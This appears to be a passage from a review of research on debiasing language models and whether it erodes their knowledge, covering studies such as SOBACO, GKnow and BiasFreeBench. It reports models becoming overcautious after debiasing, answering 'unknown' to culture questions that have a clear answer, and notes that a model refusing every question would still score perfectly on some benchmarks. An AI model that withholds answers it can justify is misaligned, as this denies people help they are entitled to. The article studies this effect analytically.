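Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2024), in *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing*, compared the two approaches on eight small LaMini models, which have 61 to 256 million parameters and were trained on a larger model's output to follow instructions. Two of the debiasing methods, CDA and context debiasing, change the model's parameters. The other two change only the prompt, by adding either a request for an unbiased answer or example sentences that go against gender stereotypes.

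The 2023 comparison did not show whether a method that lowered performance less had simply removed less bias. This time, while fine-tuning each model, the researchers picked a version whose bias score was within 0.005 of the prompted model's, then compared the two on reading comprehension, inference and coreference. Fine-tuning lowered performance more than prompting did.

They also measured how much each method changed the model's internal state by giving the original and debiased models the same inputs and comparing their last-layer vectors for the final token. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

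| Method | Reading comprehension | Inference | Coreference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Context debiasing | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Prompt with instruction | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Prompt with examples | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The authors conclude that prompting is more likely to preserve what a model learned in pre-training. That is plausible, since a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, but a lower similarity doesn't show that the lost information was useful.

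The matching is also uncertain, because the paper doesn't specify which bias score was matched, and its own results show that bias tests often disagree. Across the eight models, bias scores from tests of the pre-trained model and from tests on practical tasks had correlations of only −0.02 to 0.25 after fine-tuning, and 0.29 to 0.44 with prompting. Two models that match on one test may therefore differ on another. The paper also reports performance on whole benchmarks, without the separate scores for gender-related instances that two of its authors had recommended a year earlier.

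### From shared words to shared content

In the second paper, *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) build on the 2023 argument. They accept that general benchmarks can hide the loss of performance from debiasing, but point out that the 2023 study selected test items by their words alone. They instead chose cultural commonsense, the knowledge that members of a community share about such things as customs and rank, because its content resembles social bias. Like a stereotype, it lets people draw conclusions about someone from a small cue.

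Their Japanese benchmark, SOBACO, consists of paired questions. In one pair, Sato and Suzuki went to the same high school, and the question is which of them is in the superior position. The options in both versions are "Sato", "Suzuki" and "unknown". The bias version adds that Sato's education ended with high school while Suzuki graduated from a prestigious university. This doesn't settle who ranks higher, so the right answer is "unknown". In the culture version, Suzuki bows deeply when Sato enters the meeting room, and a reader who knows Japanese etiquette will answer "Sato".

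The researchers wrote such pairs about age, gender and rank, and kept only templates that at least three of four Japanese crowdworkers had approved, which left 66 pairs. Varying the names, the wording and the order of the options turned these into 11,952 questions. The bias score is

$$B = \frac{n_b - n_{cb}}{n}$$

where $n_b$ is the number of stereotyped answers, $n_{cb}$ the number that reverse the stereotype, and $n$ the number of valid answers. For culture questions the score is accuracy. They also ran JCommonsenseQA, a Japanese test of general knowledge with questions such as which city is the capital of the United States.

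They tested ten models: four versions of Llama 3.1, four of Swallow (Llama with further training on Japanese), GPT-4o-mini, and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that reasons step by step before answering. Each received a neutral prompt and four debiasing prompts. The mildest added a warning against biased answers, and another asked for a reason for every option. The two strongest took two steps. In one, the model first identified and explained the stereotyped option. In the other, it answered, then answered again after a reminder to avoid stereotypes.

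When a prompt reduced the bias score, accuracy on the culture questions usually fell too, by up to 75%. This is a relative change, so a model that had answered half of the questions correctly would now answer about one in eight correctly. Accuracy on JCommonsenseQA mostly changed little. Across all 40 combinations of model and prompt, the rank correlation between the change in bias and the change in accuracy was 0.610 for the culture questions and 0.029 for general commonsense. The correlations for single models are much weaker evidence because each is based on four prompts.

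The effect appeared with fine-tuning as well as with prompts. Yamamoto and colleagues fine-tuned one Swallow model on parts of BBQ, an English benchmark of questions about stereotypes, leaving out the categories that overlap with their own. The model's bias score and cultural accuracy both fell.

### Lost knowledge or more caution?

A prompt that merely made a model more hesitant could also produce these results. "Unknown" is the right answer to every bias question but to only about 2% of the culture questions, so a more hesitant model would do better on the bias questions and worse on the culture questions.

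Suppose the prompt causes the model to replace a fraction $a$ of its named answers with "unknown", whatever the question. The numbers of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers both fall by that fraction, so the bias score $B$ becomes $(1-a)B$. Accuracy $A$ on the culture questions becomes roughly $(1-a)A$. Both scores fall by about the same percentage, so a comparison of several prompts would show a strong correlation between them even if the model had lost no knowledge.

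The figures needed to check this are in an appendix table, which shows how often four of the models chose "unknown" with the neutral prompt and with the prompt that asks for a second answer.

| Model | Bias questions, neutral | Bias questions, debiased | Culture questions, neutral | Culture questions, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B Instruct | 58% | 94% | 25% | 84% |
| Swallow 70B Instruct | 50% | 84% | 24% | 67% |
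| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 47% | 7% | 46% |
| DeepSeek 70B | 79% | 83% | 17% | 23% |

The first three models began answering "unknown" far more often on questions that have a definite answer. Yamamoto and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to this increase.

Their data allow a rough estimate of how often the Swallow model was correct when it did name someone. The average probability it gave to the correct culture answer fell from 0.50 to 0.27. If that average approximates accuracy, as it does with the neutral prompt, then wrong names fell from about 26% of all answers to about 7%, and the share of named answers that were correct rose from about two thirds to nearly four fifths. Swallow mostly stopped naming anyone, whereas a model that had lost its cultural knowledge should have named the wrong person more often.

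The comparison with general commonsense has the same weakness. JCommonsenseQA offers no "unknown" option, so a model can't lose points by choosing it. The test is also much easier, and most models score around 90%. The authors acknowledge both problems. Adding an "unknown" option to JCommonsenseQA, or removing it from the culture questions, would show how much of the difference remains.

Excessive caution still makes a model less useful. If someone describes a bow between colleagues and asks which one is senior, "unknown" doesn't help them. But this problem is different from the loss of useful information that the 2023 paper describes, and probably easier to fix, since a better prompt might specify when an inference is justified. The researchers didn't try a prompt that mentions both stereotypes and cultural knowledge.

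The DeepSeek model's results suggest that the two can be separated. Even with the neutral prompt, it chose "unknown" for 79% of bias questions and only 17% of culture questions, and its cultural accuracy of 67% was the best of the ten. The reminder to avoid stereotypes changed little. Asking it to explain the stereotype first did more harm, doubling its "unknown" answers on culture questions to 35%. All ten models are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, which may be better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

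### Direct tests of factual gender

SOBACO tested a broader kind of knowledge than the gender words used in the 2023 paper. Other researchers have tested the original worry more directly by checking whether a debiased model still connects "king" with "he". Zakizadeh and colleagues built DiFair for this purpose in 2023, using Wikipedia and Reddit sentences, only some of which contain a real clue to gender. They found that debiasing can damage a model's use of those clues.

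Veloso and Schütze took this further in 2026 with GKnow, a larger set of prompts that separates stereotypes from factual gender. They estimated how much each neuron (a single unit in the network) contributed to stereotyped predictions, then set the output of the most influential ones to zero, a debiasing method other researchers had proposed. With 50 neurons switched off in Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities changed as follows.

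| Type of prompt | Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | Stereotyped gender | 67.7% | 47.0% |
| Stereotype | Opposite gender | 28.9% | 23.8% |
| Stereotype | Neutral word | 3.4% | 29.2% |
| Factual gender | Correct gender | 91.5% | 79.9% |
| Factual gender | Opposite gender | 7.2% | 12.4% |
| Factual gender | Neutral word | 1.3% | 7.8% |

The stereotyped answer lost more than 20 points of probability, almost all of which went to neutral words such as "they" and "person" rather than to the opposite gender. The stereotyped gender was still 2.0 times as probable as the opposite one, down only slightly from 2.3. On factual prompts, the ratio of the correct gender to the incorrect one fell from about 13 to 6. By this measure, switching off the neurons weakened correct gender distinctions much more than stereotyped ones.

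Debiasing also changed some of the model's answers. The model had preferred the correct gender on every factual prompt, and afterwards it did so on about 90%. This is clearer evidence of lost knowledge than a lower GLUE score, because the model can't answer these prompts correctly by relying on a stereotype. About half of the changed answers gave the wrong gender. A neutral answer isn't always a mistake, since "they" can refer to a woman.

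StereoSet would not have detected the damage. On its 104 suitable gender sentences, the probability of the stereotyped completion fell from 65.3% to 62.6%, a change that was not statistically significant. Veloso and Schütze warn, as Zakizadeh and colleagues had, that such damage can even look like progress on a benchmark that measures only stereotypes.

Switching off neurons is a blunt method. The dual debiasing of Limisiewicz and colleagues tries to avoid the harm by finding directions in the model's internal vectors that vary with stereotypes, and erasing them unless they also carry a strong factual signal. To test it, the researchers gave models prompts about people in various roles and fitted the equation

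$$P(\text{he}) - P(\text{she}) = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b$$

Here $x_s$ and $x_f$ are human ratings of how strongly a word suggests a man or a woman, with $x_s$ based on stereotype and $x_f$ on the word's meaning. The coefficient $a_s$ measures the influence of stereotypes and should be near zero, while $a_f$ measures the influence of factual gender and should stay high. Each cell gives $a_s$, then $a_f$.

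| Model | Original | Erasure without protection | Dual debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234, 0.311 | 0.118, 0.171 | 0.128, 0.187 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.244, 0.322 | 0.098, 0.159 | 0.119, 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262, 0.333 | 0.084, 0.157 | 0.140, 0.209 |

Dual debiasing preserves more factual gender than plain erasure in all three models, but it also leaves more of the stereotype. The ratio of $a_f$ to $a_s$ compares how much of each remains, so a higher ratio is better. For Llama 2 13B, the ratio rises from 1.62 with plain erasure to 1.73 with dual debiasing, and for the 7B model it hardly changes. For Llama 3 it falls from 1.87 to 1.49, which suggests that dual debiasing protects factual gender in that model mostly by debiasing less.

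The same experiment also shows that a general benchmark can reveal little about the effects of debiasing. In Llama 2 13B, dual debiasing cut the influence of factual gender by 36%, but accuracy on the two parts of ARC, a set of school science questions, fell only from 72.6% to 71.2% and from 46.8% to 46.1%. The drop in influence doesn't necessarily produce wrong answers, but a researcher who looked only at ARC would have had no reason to check whether it did.

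### Studies that report little or no loss

Several recent studies conclude that debiasing leaves a model's abilities intact, but they rely on the kind of check that the 2023 paper criticised.

Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) report the narrowest check in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*. They applied CDA to three BERT-type models and almost eliminated the difference between "he" and "she" in sentences about occupations. They tested the models' general performance only on SST-2, where BERT's accuracy stayed at about 92%. CDA had barely changed the overall SST-2 score in the 2023 study either, so this check was unlikely to reveal a drop in performance. Hossain and colleagues list the use of a single task as a limitation.

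In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) studied national stereotypes, such as the idea that Italians drive recklessly. One of their methods adds a vector to the model's internal activity to steer it away from the stereotype. Another switches off the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that promote it. The researchers measured the effect on performance with MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Steering did not lower the score on any of five models, while switching off heads lowered it by about 3% on average. They suggest that stereotypes are separate from factual knowledge inside the model. An overall MMLU score is weak evidence for that, since few of the questions are likely to concern the customs of particular countries. Questions about real national differences would test it better.

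The broadest comparison, *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025), tested eight debiasing methods. For the four that involve training, it also checked for side effects on BoolQ (yes/no questions), COPA (cause and effect) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Ordinary fine-tuning and two methods that learn from preferences changed these scores by at most three points on any of four models. The fourth method, task vectors, trains a biased copy of the model and subtracts the resulting parameter changes from the original. It lowered scores by 11 to 23 points on BoolQ and 13 to 34 on COPA.

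A small loss of ability means little if the method removed little bias. On BBQ, fine-tuning raised the share of unbiased answers by 0.1 points in one model and left it unchanged or lower in the other three. One of the preference methods lowered it in all four, while task vectors raised it by 9 to 40 points. In longer conversations, however, fine-tuning reduced bias in all four models, and by more than task vectors did in three of them, without the large loss of ability. This is evidence against the familiar trade-off between reducing bias and preserving ability, which the BBQ results seem to show.

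The problem that affects SOBACO could also affect Xu and colleagues' results, because they use only BBQ questions that lack the information needed for an answer and count "unknown" as unbiased. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score. BBQ also includes versions that supply the missing information, and scoring those would reveal excessive caution. Prompting is the method most likely to cause such caution, and it reduced bias more than training did on average, but they checked the capabilities of only the trained models.

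None of these three studies could have reliably detected the loss that Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki describe, because each reports scores only for whole benchmarks. The task-vector result shows that such scores can still reveal severe general damage.

### When should the answers differ?

All of the debiasing above aims at equal treatment of groups, which isn't always the right target. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, define bias as distance from whatever distribution suits the application. Depending on the use, that may be equal probabilities for men and women or the real proportions, which for dental assistants in the United States are 8% men and 92% women. Two Llama models that were almost perfectly balanced by the first standard were clearly biased by the second. If someone asks who usually does a job, a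 model debiased towards equality may give a less accurate answer.

Their study also offers some of the best recent support for the 2023 argument. They fine-tuned three BERT-type models towards equality, and the GLUE scores held steady. They then measured how well the models predicted missing words in two collections of text. One, WikiText-103, consists of general Wikipedia articles. The other, GAP, consists of Wikipedia passages chosen because they contain ambiguous gendered pronouns. Prediction error rose more on GAP for every model:

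| Model | Increase in error on GAP | Increase in error on WikiText-103 (test set) |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| BERT-base | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| BERT-large | 14.5% | 11.8% |

The same pattern appeared when they trained the models, including the two Llama models, towards real proportions. The passages differ in more than their pronouns, so this isn't a perfect control. But both collections come from the same source, and the losses are larger where gender matters more.

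Shrestha and Srinivasan also retrained the models with an older method that evens out attention between words such as "he" and "she". BERT-base's prediction error rose from under 0.5 to 10.8, about as bad as guessing at random from its vocabulary. Yet the method's developers had reported that GLUE performance held up. The two results come from separately trained models, so they can't be compared directly, but they fit the conjecture by Meade and colleagues that fine-tuning on a GLUE task can restore what debiasing destroyed. If so, a good score after fine-tuning is weak evidence of how well a debiased model works without fine-tuning.
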